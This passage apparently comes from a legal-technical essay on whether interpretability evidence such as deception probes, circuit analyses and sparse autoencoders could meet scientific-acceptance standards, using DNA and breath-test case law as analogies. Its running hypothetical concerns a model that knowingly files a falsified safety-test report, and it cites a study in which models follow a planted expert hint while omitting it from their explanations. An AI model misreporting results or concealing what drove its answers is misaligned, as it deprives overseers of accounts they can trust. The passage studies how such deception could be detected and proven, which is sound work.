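Judges can also avoid the question by treating a new use of an accepted method as a matter of relevance. In *People v. Nelson*, investigators had solved a 1976 murder by searching a DNA database. Searching a database makes a coincidental match more likely. If a profile occurs in one person in a million, and the true source is not among the database's 184,000 samples, the chance that someone in it matches is about 17%. The California Supreme Court still allowed the ordinary product rule, calling its use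 here "a question of relevance, not scientific acceptance", according to Prison Legal News' *Cold Case Hits Use Vastly Exaggerated DNA "Match" Statistics*.

Researchers might accept a probe for checking one disputed statement. A court that followed *Nelson* might then let inspectors use the probe to screen thousands of models without asking again whether it is generally accepted, even though most of the probe's flags could be wrong in that use.

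### A laboratory that vouched for itself

New York's highest court examined much more closely who had accepted the methods. The case concerned a fatal shooting in the Bronx in 2008. Police later found the gun in the apartment of a former girlfriend of the defendant, Cadman Williams, and the city's Office of Chief Medical Examiner found DNA from at least two people on it. Standard testing could not link the mixture to Williams, so the laboratory used two methods it had developed itself.

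The first was low copy number testing. The laboratory ran 31 PCR cycles instead of the usual 28, which can produce up to eight times as many copies (2³ = 8). But when a sample contains only a few DNA molecules, chance has a large effect on which ones the reaction copies. A genetic variant that a contributor has may be missing from the result (drop-out), and a stray fragment may appear as if it belonged there (drop-in).

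The second was the Forensic Statistical Tool (FST), a program that takes estimated rates of drop-out and drop-in and calculates a likelihood ratio:

LR = P(DNA data | Williams and one unknown person) ÷ P(DNA data | two unknown people)

For the handle of the gun, FST first gave a ratio of 4.13 million. After additional testing it gave 125 million.

Before trial, the defence asked for a Frye hearing. It offered an expert's sworn statement and ten articles and comments, including *Low Copy Number Typing Has Yet to Achieve "General Acceptance"*, co-written by Bruce Budowle, a pioneer of American DNA analysis. Only one other publicly funded American laboratory used low copy number typing, to identify missing persons. The prosecution replied that New York trial courts had already admitted low copy number results 140 times, that a state commission had approved both methods, and that the chemistry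 was the same as in ordinary testing. The trial judge refused a hearing, relying mainly on a 2010 decision, *People v. Megnath*, that about ten other trial judges had also followed.

In March 2020 the New York Court of Appeals held in *People v Williams* (2020) that refusing the hearing was an abuse of discretion. The court said the test was "scientific community approval, not judicial fiat." It gave no weight to the ten later decisions because they all rested on *Megnath*, where the judge had relied largely on the laboratory's own support for its method. Use in foreign courts did not help either, because nobody had shown that those courts apply a standard as exacting as New York's.

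The prosecution argued that FST must be accepted because it was made entirely of accepted mathematics. The judges thought this argument might have succeeded if FST only combined known formulas. But the city laboratory had written the program, was its only user, and had kept the code from outside scientists, which the court called "an invitation to bias." The court also called the state commission's approval an "insular endorsement" that could count as some evidence at a hearing but could not replace the hearing.

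The secrecy also made it unfair to ask the defence to prove there was a scientific dispute. Scientists cannot criticise a program in detail if they cannot examine it, so the lack of published criticism was weak evidence that they accepted it.

*Williams* was narrower than this language suggests. The court did not decide that either method failed the Frye test, and it upheld the conviction because the other evidence, including video of the shooting, was overwhelming. It reached the same result the same day in *People v Foster-Bey* (2020).

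Three of the seven judges agreed that there should have been a hearing, but for a different reason. The majority was concerned with who had accepted the methods. Chief Judge Janet DiFiore thought that the state's scientific reviewers deserved much more credit, but she questioned whether what they had accepted covered this sample. The swab from the trigger had yielded 17.2 picograms (trillionths of a gram) of DNA, and the laboratory seemed to have validated its rules for interpreting mixtures only down to 25.

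The court also said that judges may hold a Frye hearing on a familiar technique if scientific opinion has changed, since "Familiarity does not always breed accuracy". California judges have similar discretion under the exception for changed scientific opinion in *People v. Venegas*.

### TrueAllele and the source code

Two years later the same court approved a privately owned program whose developer also kept its source code secret. A man had been strangled in his apartment in 2010, and the state police laboratory could conclude little from the DNA on his shirt collar. Like most laboratories, it ignored peaks below a fixed height because small peaks may be noise. That left usable data at 4 of 15 DNA locations, and for the back of the collar the laboratory calculated that about 1 unrelated person in 1,088 could have contributed.

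The company Cybergenetics then analysed the same data with its program TrueAllele, which also uses the small peaks. The program proposes many combinations of contributors' profiles and spends more time on those that fit the peaks better, a procedure called Markov chain Monte Carlo. For the same collar sample, it produced a ratio of 170 quintillion in favour of John Wakefield being a contributor.

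In *People v. Wakefield* (2022), the trial judge had held a hearing, and the New York Court of Appeals found that it had established general acceptance of a DNA analysis program. Scientists had conducted about 25 validation studies of the program. Mark Perlin, the founder of the company behind it, had taken part in most of them, but four were independent, and several had appeared in peer-reviewed journals. The defence called no expert at the hearing. The court saw no need for outsiders to read the source code, because the studies showed that the program gave accurate and reproducible results on DNA from known contributors.

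Most forensic laboratories were not yet using the approach at the time of the hearing, so TrueAllele should have failed if acceptance meant common practice. The court relied instead on evidence of accuracy and the standing of the bodies that had approved the program. In effect, it applied much of the third position, which favours measured accuracy, while calling it general acceptance.

Judge Jenny Rivera voted to uphold the conviction on the other evidence but rejected this reasoning. She pointed out that Perlin had taken part in all nine validation studies in evidence, and that the agencies the majority counted as the relevant community had approved the program without seeing its code. DiFiore, who wrote the majority opinion, had defended the same kind of official approval from the minority side in *Williams*, and Rivera called the change "a jarring turnabout". Rivera also quoted a letter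 in which Perlin claimed that one of those agencies, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, lacked expertise in modern statistical analysis.

She also raised a problem with versions. TrueAllele had gone through 25 version numbers since 1999, and Perlin testified that his team had made no effort to preserve the earlier ones, so nobody could repeat a test on an old version. However, the last significant update had been in 2008, which makes it less likely that the program used in this case differed much from the one in the later studies.

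*Wakefield* fits a wider pattern. Cen, Ismael and Zheng (2026), in *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof*, identified 24 criminal cases in which the defence fought for access to TrueAllele's source code, and courts refused to order disclosure in 21 of them. Courts refused in 12 of 13 cases under the Frye test and in 3 of 4 under Daubert, so the choice of standard seems to have made little difference, although four Daubert cases are too few to show much. All the cases concern TrueAllele, and courts might treat other software differently.

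The three exceptions are among the more recent cases. In one, *State v. Pickett* (2021), what had happened with FST influenced a New Jersey appeals court. A federal judge had ordered the New York laboratory to disclose FST's code, and experts who read it found a function missing from both the published description and the validation study.

### What the judge accepted in People v. Burrus

The hidden function came up again when Judge Danny Chun of Kings County Supreme Court held the kind of hearing that *Williams* had called for, in a case about a 1980 murder. The laboratory had recovered 19 picograms of DNA from under the victim's fingernail, and FST gave a ratio of 476 million in favour of James Burrus as a contributor. Chun heard eight witnesses over nine months of 2022. In *People v Burrus* (2023), he ruled that both low copy number testing and FST were generally accepted and admitted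 the results.

The evidence about FST shows how a small change can undo a validation. The day after the laboratory began using the program on cases, the program produced a negative likelihood ratio, which is impossible because neither probability in the ratio can be negative. A programmer making unrelated changes had accidentally deleted a couple of words of code. The laboratory restored the validated code and added a safeguard called the 0.97 cap. If the frequencies of the versions seen at one place in the genome add up to 0.97 or more, the program now gives that place a ratio of one, so it counts for neither side.

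The laboratory reran some of its earlier samples and tested 1,246 profiles of people who had not contributed, but it did not repeat the whole validation. Users got no warning when the cap was operating.

It is less clear whether the cap did any harm. Cen and colleagues write that it was later shown to overstate the likelihood of guilt. At the hearing, two prosecution experts said that it shifted results about equally in both directions. Jeanna Matthews, a computer scientist who testified for the defence, had compared the two versions on 28,000 profiles of people who had not contributed. Each version wrongly favoured inclusion 23 times, but for different people, so the choice of version could determine whether the program implicated a particular innocent person.

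Matthews and a software engineer, Nathaniel Adams, judged FST by the standards of their own profession. Engineers recommend that independent teams verify software whose failure would be catastrophic, and the two considered a long prison sentence catastrophic. Chun answered that no forensic body required such verification. If he had counted software engineers as part of the relevant community, FST would have had much more trouble passing the general acceptance test.

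Chun's analysis of low copy number testing depended on what exactly scientists had to accept. Budowle approved of the technique for identifying missing persons and generating leads, but not as proof in a criminal trial. Chun thought this made no sense, since the science was the same. This is the weakest part of his reasoning, because missing-person cases often involve one person's DNA, while criminal samples are often mixtures, and a mistaken lead is easier to correct than a mistaken conviction. Mitchell Holland, a scientist who had supported the laboratory's method in 2009, told the lab in a 2016 email that the approach wasn't generally accepted, "depending on how you frame things".

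Chun framed the question broadly, asking whether scientists accepted low copy number testing when a laboratory performs it properly. He left the jury to consider whether 19 picograms was too little. About two years earlier, in 2022, a New Jersey appeals court had reached the opposite conclusion about the same laboratory's methods in *State v. Rochat*, holding that neither was generally accepted. It asked the prosecution to "clearly establish" wide acceptance, which Chun considered more than New York law requires.

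By then the laboratory had stopped using either method on new samples. The national DNA database was about to require 20 places in the genome instead of 13, and Identifiler could not test that many, so the laboratory announced in 2016 that it would switch to a new kit. It had validated FST only for samples copied with Identifiler, and it moved to STRmix rather than validate FST again. The laboratory's validation covered only one combination of kit and software, but the judge was willing to call the method accepted in general.

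### Comparative bullet lead analysis

*Williams* includes comparative bullet lead analysis in its cautionary list of once-accepted techniques. Starting in the 1960s, FBI chemists measured traces of elements such as antimony, arsenic and copper in bullets from a crime scene and in a suspect's ammunition. If the amounts matched, they testified that the bullets probably came from the same batch of lead, and sometimes suggested they came from the same box.

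In 2004 a committee of the National Research Council found that the chemists measured the elements in bullet lead accurately but that their measurements did not support the conclusion. A single batch of lead might make as few as 12,000 small-calibre bullets or as many as 35 million, so thousands of other people could own bullets that matched a suspect's. The FBI stopped the tests in 2005, after performing them in about 2,500 cases. Prosecutors had used the results at trial in a minority of these.

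Courts overturned some convictions, but a method's acceptance at the time of trial could also protect a verdict. A Maryland jury convicted James Kulbicki of murder in 1995 after hearing this kind of evidence. In 2014 the state's highest court ordered a new trial because his lawyers had failed to challenge the analysis. The US Supreme Court reversed that decision in *Maddox v. Kulbicki* (2015), reasoning that the technique was widely accepted in 1995 and competent lawyers had no reason to doubt it then.

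The mistake would be easy to repeat with a probe. Inspectors can measure a model's activations as accurately as the chemists measured antimony, but the inference from the measurement to a conclusion is doubtful, and a field can get that inference wrong for decades even when its measurements are accurate.

### Choosing the community in the treaty case

In the case of the falsified safety tests, the inspectors have a deception probe score and want to show that the model knew its report was false. A panel that required general acceptance could count three groups as the relevant community:

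- **Interpretability researchers, many of them at AI companies.** They know most about how probes fail. But the accused developer or its competitors may employ them, and under *Williams* a method needs support from people with no professional interest in its acceptance.
- **Machine-learning researchers in general.** There are far more of them, and most would readily accept that a classifier can work on activations. Few have tested one on deception, so their acceptance would mostly concern the principle.
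- **Statisticians.** They can judge whether a validation study measured the false positive rate properly. They have no special knowledge of what the activations mean.

The answer also depends on which claim each group has to accept. Nobody has polled the groups, so the entries below are estimates based on the published evidence.

| Claim | Interpretability researchers | Machine-learning researchers in general | Statisticians |
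|---|---|---|---|
| A linear probe can detect some properties of a text | Accepted | Almost certainly accepted | Accepted, as ordinary classification |
| Linear probes can detect deception | Not accepted; specialists have published many failures | Most have no basis for a view | Accepted only for the kinds of lies and models in the tests |
| This probe separates lies from honest mistakes in this model | Open until outsiders have tested it | Open | Could accept it after a sound validation study |

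A panel could therefore reach almost any result by choosing how to word the claim and which witnesses to hear. Under the first claim, the probe passes whichever group the panel asks. Under the second, it fails if the panel asks the specialists, who know the subject best. Under the third, it could pass if the panel asks statisticians, even if specialists disagree about why it works.

The DNA cases suggest that different scientific communities can answer different questions about a method. In California, population geneticists were the relevant community for the product rule, although many of them had probably never typed a crime-scene sample. A panel could likewise ask statisticians about the error rates and interpretability researchers about whether the test cases separate lies from honest mistakes. The second question has to go to the specialists, as the trouble with role-play in the deception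 probes showed.

### Probing in general, or this probe on this model

Defenders of the older methods want the panel to follow the California kit cases. Under that approach, once an appeals court had accepted linear probes, courts would treat each new probe like a new kit, and the accused could contest only whether the analyst had followed correct procedures.

Probes differ from DNA kits in an important way. Human DNA has the same structure in everyone, and a laboratory can check a new kit against the old one on the same blood. But analysts have to train a new probe for each model, and models may represent deception differently. Von Klinski and colleagues found that the "Did you lie?" probe failed the compliance test on one model and passed it on another. Natarajan and colleagues found that the wording of the training prompt can also change what a probe detects. Probes involve a good deal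 of interpretation, so they are closer to STRmix than to Profiler Plus.

No method could meet a requirement that the field accept each individual probe, which sceptics might therefore demand. The inspectors would have built their probe for one investigation, perhaps a few weeks earlier, and the field would not have had time to form a view of it.

The claim that the field has to accept could lie between these two. Researchers could accept a procedure that includes a test the probe must pass, such as flagging fewer than 1% of several hundred honest mistakes made by the same model. The panel would then check whether the inspectors followed the procedure and whether their probe passed, which is close to the last step of the Kelly test. The control tasks and causal tests that Barez and colleagues recommend for probing cover part of such a procedure. The field has not agreed on the rest, especially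 what counts as an honest mistake and how many the test needs, so a probe offered as proof today would still fail at this level. But researchers could agree on these points without first settling what deception looks like inside a model.

### Independent testing and old findings

Like the New York laboratory, the inspectors would be the sole developer and sole user of their probe. They could fix this more easily than the laboratory did, because a linear probe on one layer can consist of only about 4,000 numbers, which they could publish in full. But nobody can see from a list of weights whether a probe detects lying or role-play. Outside experts would also need the training examples, the layer, the threshold and the test results, and above all they would need to run the probe on the model.

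In *Williams* and *Wakefield*, the side that offered the evidence, or its supplier, kept the code secret. Here the accused developer controls the model, so it could refuse to let outside scientists test it and then argue that no independent scientist had confirmed the probe. A panel should reject that argument if the inspectors had proposed access under reasonable safeguards.

If the panel found a breach and researchers later discovered that probes of this kind mistake confusion for deceit, the Californian exception would let the next accused state reopen the question of acceptance. It would not by itself help the state that had already lost, and *Kulbicki* shows that a method's acceptance at the time can count against a party seeking a new hearing. A later panel could still retest the evidence if the inspectors had kept the model, the disputed text and the exact probe. In *Burrus*, the laboratory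 could analyse DNA from under the fingernail decades after the 1980 autopsy, with methods that did not exist in 1980, only because somebody had kept the sample.

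## Whether two competent analysts reach the same finding

If a later panel's expert repeats the inspectors' analysis with the same settings and gets the same score, she has shown that the inspectors made no slip, but not that another competent analyst, working from scratch with her own settings, would have reached the same finding.

PCAST required forensic methods to be reproducible, meaning that competent analysts reach the same finding. Reproducibility also matters for general acceptance, because scientists can hardly accept a method's readings if they get different readings from the same model.

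Interpretability methods differ in how many choices they leave to the analyst. Two analysts who train a linear probe by logistic regression, with the same examples, layer and penalty on large weights, will get the same probe, because the function they minimise has a single lowest point. Circuit discovery leaves many more choices open, and sparse autoencoders can give different results even when analysts make all the same choices.

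### The choices behind a circuit

Much of the evidence concerns a small task that researchers have long used for practice. Given "When Anna and Tom went to the shop, Tom gave a book to", a language model should continue with "Anna". Researchers call this indirect object identification. They often study it in GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 12 layers, whose parts pass information to one another over 32,491 connections. An analyst looking for the circuit typically works like this:

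1. She runs the model on the sentence and on a corrupted version, for instance one with different names.
2. For each connection, she replaces the value it carries in the normal run with its value from the corrupted run, and records how much the model's preference for the right name changes. This change is the connection's importance score. Testing every connection takes a long time, so most analysts estimate the scores from gradients, which show how sensitive the output is to small changes.
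3. She averages the scores over many sentences.
4. She keeps the highest-scoring connections and checks how well they reproduce the model's behaviour without the rest.

In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025), Méloux, Portet and Peyrard measured how much the circuit changes when the analyst changes only the sentences. They made 100 datasets by sampling from the original with replacement, so that each repeated some sentences and left others out, and searched for the circuit again on each one. They compared circuits using the Jaccard index, the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number found in at least one of them. The index averaged 0.56 across three models and three simple language tasks. Rewording the prompts changed the circuits less, with an index of 0.80. The researchers tentatively suggest a minimum index of 0.8 under resampling for calling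 a circuit stable.

The circuits vary partly because a connection's importance varies from one sentence to the next. In GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of a connection's exact importance score was often about half the mean. With a fast gradient estimate of the score, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

Changing the analyst's settings could alter the circuit more. In one comparison on a version of Llama 3.2 with about a billion parameters, two settings produced circuits of 10 and 28 connections that shared only three (a Jaccard index of 0.086). Yet the circuits disagreed with the full model on 20% and 19% of the test prompts, so the error rates alone gave an analyst no reason to prefer either one.

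### Mahale's study of 15,840 analyses

A court would care less about individual connections than about what the expert concludes from them, and two different circuits might support the same conclusion. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, tested whether they do, using the description of a system's general logic that the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to file in their technical documentation. Mahale asked whether two analysts who used the same tool on the same model would file the same description.

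The study ran circuit discovery on GPT-2 small for the indirect object identification task, using every combination of options across seven kinds of choice. Every option came from a published implementation. Mahale preregistered the study, publicly committing to the plan and the thresholds for success before the main run, and drafted abstracts for both possible outcomes in advance.

The plan included 18,480 specifications, each a complete set of choices. One of the seven ways of scoring connections crashed every time because of an error in the software library, which left 15,840. In 8,279 of those, no circuit met the analyst's standard of quality, so 7,561 produced a claim. Fixed code turned each circuit into a statement about whether the behaviour arose mainly in the early, middle or late layers, and whether the circuit was sparse, moderate or distributed. Mahale did not use a language model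 for this step because variation in its output would have mixed with variation among the circuits.

Mahale measured disagreement in two ways. The **flip rate** is the probability that two different specifications, picked at random, give different claims. If N specifications produced a claim, and n꜀ of them produced claim c, then:

F = 1 − Σ n꜀(n꜀ − 1) ÷ [N(N − 1)]

The **modal share** is the fraction of specifications that support the commonest claim:

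π* = (largest n꜀) ÷ N

Suppose ten analysts study a model, and five conclude that a behaviour arises in the early layers, three in the late layers and two in the middle. Of the N(N − 1) = 90 ordered pairs of analysts, 5×4 + 3×2 + 2×1 = 28 agree, so the flip rate is 1 − 28/90 = 0.69. Two analysts chosen at random would therefore disagree more than two-thirds of the time, even though half of the analysts gave the most common answer (a modal share of 0.5).

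In Mahale's study the flip rate was 73.2%, and the highest possible rate with the nine claims that appeared was 88.9%. The most common claim, with a 41.1% share, was that a distributed circuit in the early layers produced the behaviour. The next, with 28.5%, was that a sparse circuit in the late layers did. These two claims contradict each other, although they describe the same model doing the same task.

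Mahale proposes letting a company file a claim only if its modal share is at least 1 − α, where a regulator chooses the tolerance α. The result fails at all three tolerances in the plan, 5%, 10% and 20%. A court might want a stricter rule than the 20% tolerance, because if 80% of specifications support one claim and the other 20% all support a single rival, two specifications chosen at random still disagree 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of the time. For two experts to agree nine times out of ten, the modal share would have to be about 95%.

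### Fixing the settings one at a time

An obvious response is to make all analysts use the same settings. Mahale calculated how much disagreement would remain if they had to agree on one kind of choice and could still vary the others:

| Choice | What the analyst decides | Options | Flip rate once everyone makes the same choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation metric | How to measure whether the circuit reproduces the behaviour | 4 | 59.4% |
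| Ablation | What to put in place of a connection's normal value | 7 | 70.1% |
| Discovery objective | How to score the connections | 7, of which 6 ran | 70.2% |
| Threshold | How good a circuit has to be | 3 | 70.7% |
| Corruption | How to alter the sentence for the comparison run | 4 | 70.9% |
| Prompt variant | Which form of the prompt to use | 2 | 72.3% |
| Random seed | Which sentences to sample | 5 | 73.1% |

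The choice of metric affects analysts' claims most, but even when analysts use the same metric, they disagree more often than not. The ablation and corruption settings together explained 78.8% of the variation in circuit size, while the metric explained only 0.7%. A standards body that looked only at the circuits would therefore standardise ablation, which would do very little to make the claims agree.

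Circuit size has a larger effect than any of the seven choices, but the analyst doesn't choose it directly. When Mahale compared only circuits of the same size, the flip rate fell to 27.5%. That average includes circuits of 5,000 and 10,000 connections, which cover so much of the network that they all led to the same claim. At the smaller sizes, the rate ranged from 34% to 58% and averaged about 45%.

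The circuits do contain some information. Mahale also ran random sets of connections of the same sizes through the same code. At equal size, the random circuits had a flip rate of 42.3%, compared with 27.5% for the real ones. Before the correction for size, the random circuits had looked more consistent, because a random set of 1,000 or more connections touches every component in the model and so can produce only one claim.

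The circuits Mahale compared were not interchangeable, at least on a test of whether pairs of them got the same individual sentences right and wrong. The pairs agreed on 60% of sentences, almost exactly what chance would produce given how accurate the circuits were. Their Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.015. Mahale ran this test because a network can contain several circuits that do the same computation, as Bayat Makou and colleagues reported earlier in 2026, so the differences between the circuits could have been superficial.

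These findings come from one author's preprint about one small model and one task, and the rate could be very different elsewhere. The surviving specifications also overrepresent one of the four metrics, which almost never rejected a circuit, while the others rejected between 63% and 78%. That metric therefore accounts for 52% of the claims instead of the planned 25%.

The study also counts every combination of settings equally, including combinations that few people would use. Analysts share training and software defaults, so two of them picked at random would probably agree more often than two random combinations. In a contested breach finding, however, each side chooses its own expert. The accused state's expert could try hundreds of defensible settings and report one that contradicts the inspectors. Judging by Mahale's figures, she would find one quickly.

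### Whether there is a single right explanation

More data and better estimates could remove some of this disagreement. But if several explanations are equally correct, analysts could still disagree after fixing every error. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable when enough data would determine a single value for it. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether explanations of neural networks are identifiable in that sense.

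They trained a very small network to compute XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. XOR can be built from simpler logical steps in several ways. One is to check that at least one input is 1 and then rule out the case where both are. Another is to check separately for "A but not B" and "B but not A". The network had only two hidden layers of three neurons, so they could test every possible circuit.

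Researchers found 85 circuits in a small neural network that reproduced its behaviour perfectly. For each circuit, they then looked for ways to assign each neuron a logical step that fitted its activations. They found about 536 per circuit on average, or 45,543 explanations in total, most of them incompatible with one another. When they trained more networks and widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one.

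These are toy networks, and some evidence suggests the problem could be milder in larger ones. When the researchers trained a network to compute several functions at once, the number of explanations fell, at least up to four functions. Language models do many things at once, so they may allow fewer alternative explanations. Méloux and colleagues reply that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale has to show why.

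They also take seriously the view that an explanation doesn't have to be unique. Classical mechanics has two formulations, Lagrangian and Hamiltonian, that describe the world differently but predict the same results, and physicists don't consider this a flaw. On this view, an explanation only has to predict what the system will do and help people control it.

How far that defence works in court depends on the finding. Under all 45,543 explanations, the network computes XOR, so a judge who needed to know only that would not have to choose among them. In the falsified safety tests case, the panel needs to know whether the model's knowledge of the failed trials contributed to its false report. If every good explanation includes that knowledge, it does not matter that experts place it in different layers. If some explanations include it but others that fit equally well do not, the panel has no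 basis for a finding.

Analysts can look for this common ground by running the analysis under many settings and keeping what most of them share. *CIRCUS* (2026) does this by counting how often each connection appears across a family of settings, then sorting connections into core, contingent and noise. The paper tests the method only on short factual prompts in models of one to two billion parameters. The result also depends on which settings the analyst includes. In Mahale's much wider grid of settings, the median pair of circuits shared 4% of their connections, so the core there might be very small.

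### Sparse autoencoders from different starting points

With sparse autoencoders, two analysts can make identical choices and still get different results. Training starts from random values, and the function it minimises has many low points, so the result depends on the starting values.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, measured how much the random seed changes the features an autoencoder learns. They trained pairs of autoencoders on the same activations in the same order, changing only the seed that set the starting values. They then matched the components of the two autoencoders using an algorithm that finds the best overall pairing. They counted a component as shared if the direction that reads the activation and the direction that rebuilds it each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with its partner's.

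The two autoencoders shared 42% of their components for a small model, Pythia-160M, and 30% for Llama 3 8B, where they were larger, each with about 131,000 components. Among nine autoencoders trained on Pythia-160M, about 35% of the components in any one appeared in none of the others.

Some of the unshared components were interpretable. One run produced a component for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label predicted fairly well when it would activate. Its closest partner in the other run responded to characters inside longer words, often in foreign languages. An analyst who had only the other run's autoencoder would have had no reason to think that the country-name component existed.

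Autoencoders with the older penalty on total component strength agreed better across seeds than the newer TopK type, and earlier studies of smaller autoencoders with the older penalty had found more than 90% agreement. Barez and colleagues add that common and clearly defined components tend to reappear when the seed changes, while rare ones vary a lot. A component for deception could fall into either group.

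If the inspectors rely on a "deception" component, the accused state's analyst may train her own autoencoder and honestly report that she found no such component. Her result would prove little, since her autoencoder could have missed the component by chance, but the inspectors' finding would also be weaker evidence than it first seemed.

Researchers can get more consistent components by fine-tuning the language model together with the autoencoder so that the directions overlap less. Barez and colleagues call this a promising way to make the components identifiable. But it is of little help to an inspector, because fine-tuning changes the model being inspected.

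### Lan and colleagues' proposal for auditing

In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (June 2026), Lan, Oozeer and colleagues argue that interpretability researchers need a way to check their field's findings. They begin with two peer-reviewed papers, Chughtai and colleagues (2023) and Stander and colleagues (2024), that offered conflicting explanations of the same mechanism in a neural network. Both looked credible. Wu and colleagues (2025) found that each was partly right, and that nobody could compare them directly because the two teams had used different experimental methods.

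Both papers had passed peer review, which should worry a judge because courts treat publication as a sign of reliability, as the New York court did in *Wakefield*. A court that heard the matter in 2024 could have admitted either explanation on that basis. About a year after the second paper, specialists worked out what had gone wrong, which is mildly encouraging.

Lan and colleagues propose three things:

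- a public platform where researchers post replications, failed attempts and criticisms that don't fit into papers, and can revise them at any time
- guidelines that the community develops from what it learns there
- a system that traces each claim back to the experiments and assumptions it depends on

Their draft guidelines include simple checks, such as running a method on scrambled or random models to confirm that it stops finding things, and testing circuits with several kinds of corrupted prompt. A lawyer could use such a list to cross-examine an expert. Tracing claims to their sources would also help a court see which findings lose their support when researchers withdraw an early result.

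The proposal is more useful as evidence about the state of the field than as a solution. Lan and colleagues write that the field still lacks agreement on good standards, that nobody should adopt or trust an auditing system until people have tested it in practice, and that a study can pass a checklist and still be wrong. Six of the seven authors are affiliated with one company, Martian. One of those six, Fazl Barez, also contributed to the field's other calls for stricter standards.

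### What a replication on a frontier model would settle

Mahale's result doesn't establish the flip rate for a frontier model, because GPT-2 small is much smaller than the models that a treaty would cover. Circuits were less stable in the billion-parameter Llama models than in GPT-2 small, and autoencoders shared fewer components on Llama 3 8B than on Pythia-160M. Both findings suggest that consistency declines with model size. But these studies measured overlap between circuits or components, and Mahale's figures show that the claims don't always follow the same pattern.

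Mahale preregistered a replication with 924 circuit searches on Pythia-160m but had not run it when the paper appeared. That model is about the same size as GPT-2 small, so the replication would test whether the result depends on the model's architecture but provide little evidence about the effect of scale.

Replicating the GPT-2 result on a frontier model would show whether circuit claims are stable in the systems that matter. A flip rate of 5% would mean that the GPT-2 result was probably a quirk of small models or of the task, and sceptics would lose one of their better arguments. If the rate stayed near 70%, inspectors could not use circuit claims as proof unless everyone used the same settings. Whether a treaty should specify those settings is a separate question.

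Such a study would take a lot of computation. Calculating exact scores takes two runs of the model for each connection on each sentence, or about 6.5 million runs for GPT-2 small and 100 sentences. Larger models have many more connections, so researchers would have to rely on faster estimates, which add their own noise. They would also need the weights, which for most frontier models requires the developer's cooperation. A large open model would be a reasonable substitute.

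The choice of task matters as much as the choice of model. A treaty body would learn more if the researchers replaced the "early or late layers" question with one that a breach depends on, such as whether a model lied or made a mistake. They could test deception probes in the same way with far fewer resources. Natarajan and colleagues came close to such a test when they trained 2,000 probes with different settings, but they reported how well the probes ranked whole datasets. Inspectors need to know how often two reasonable probes would give opposite verdicts on one statement.

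Testers could also give the same model to ten teams and let them work as they normally would, to see how often analysts disagree.

### Agreement and accuracy

Disagreement among analyses limits how accurate they can be as a group. If only one of the nine claims in Mahale's study is right, at most 41.1% of the specifications can have found it, because no claim had more support than that. In that case, a court could tell that most of the analyses were wrong without knowing which claim was true. The limit does not apply if several explanations are equally correct, but then an expert should not present one of them as the only correct one.

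Agreement between analysts does not guarantee that their finding is correct. The random circuits of 1,000 or more connections agreed with each other every time, even though they contained no information about how the model works. Analysts can also agree because they share a source of error. One team compared sparse autoencoder components across neighbouring layers of Google's Gemma 2 models and found that they matched closely. But Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that every autoencoder in the collection had started from the same random seed, which probably explains much of the match.

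Researchers can repeat an experiment, get the same answer each time and still misread it. Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, gave language models multiple-choice questions along with a claim that an expert had picked a particular wrong answer. With the claim included, three models chose that answer 64 to 68 percentage points more often. When asked to explain their choices, the models hardly ever mentioned the expert. Eftekharizadeh wanted to know whether the models still used the claim internally while writing their explanations.

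In the strongest case, a direction in the activations identified the suggested answer very accurately, and intervening on it had a larger effect than intervening on a random direction with matching geometry. This held for all three random seeds. Many researchers would have stopped there and reported that the model used the information.

Eftekharizadeh then scrambled the labels recording which answer the expert had suggested and fitted another direction by the same procedure. This direction could not represent the suggestion, yet it reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect, so most of the effect had nothing to do with what the expert had said. Ten teams using the usual control could all have reported the same overstated finding.

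Barez and colleagues treat stability and causal validity as separate dimensions in their framework for evaluating interpretability claims, and ask researchers to report both. Only cases with known answers, such as Anthropic's hidden-goal game, can show whether analysts who agree are also right. The three teams that found the goal might well have disagreed about which connections mattered if they had compared circuits.

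## What happened when laws and treaties fixed a method version

Analysts will agree more often if a rule names the settings they must all use, whether or not those settings are good. A legal text can do this with a fixed reference, which names one version of a method, including its software, thresholds and procedures. A rolling reference adopts whatever version is current when somebody runs the test. Courts, treaty drafters and sports officials have tried both, in some cases for decades, and their records show what happened when the science or equipment changed.

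### The breath-test software that New Jersey accepted in 2008

The Alcotest 7110 is a breath-testing machine that Draeger sold to police forces. It measures alcohol in two ways, by how much infrared light the breath absorbs (the IR reading) and by a chemical reaction in a fuel cell (the EC reading). A driver normally blows twice, which gives four readings. The machine checks that they are close enough together and reports the lowest, truncated to two decimal places. In New Jersey, a result of 0.08% blood alcohol is enough to convict an ordinary driver without other evidence.

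New Jersey adopted a Draeger breathalyser because spare parts for its old machines were no longer available. In 2003 a driver challenged the new machine, and a trial court accepted it with version 3.8 of its firmware, the software built into the device. Draeger and the State Police then revised the firmware, and by the time twenty drivers in Middlesex County challenged their results, the machines ran version 3.11. The State asked the court to treat the earlier ruling as binding. The judge refused, and the state Supreme Court took over the case.

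A retired judge, Michael Patrick King, heard four months of testimony for the Supreme Court and reported in February 2007 that the machine was reliable, subject to some changes. Draeger then joined the case, and experts examined the source code, which led to a second round of hearings. Hoens (2008), in *State v. Jane H. Chun, et al*, wrote for a unanimous court that the Alcotest "utilizing New Jersey Firmware version 3.11" was generally reliable. The court also ordered the State to have the software corrected, and told courts how to handle results from the uncorrected version in the meantime:

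| Problem in version 3.11 | Correction that the court ordered | What courts had to do until then |
|---|---|---|
| Readings could lie up to 0.01, or 10% if greater, from their average | Halve the range to 0.005, or 5% if greater | Recalculate each result on a worksheet |
| The machine could lose one reading when a driver gave three breath samples | Fix the error | Recalculate on a second worksheet |
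| Women over 60 had to blow 1.5 litres of air, which some of them could not do | Lower the minimum for them to 1.2 litres | Not treat a short breath as a refusal, unless the woman had also managed 1.5 litres |
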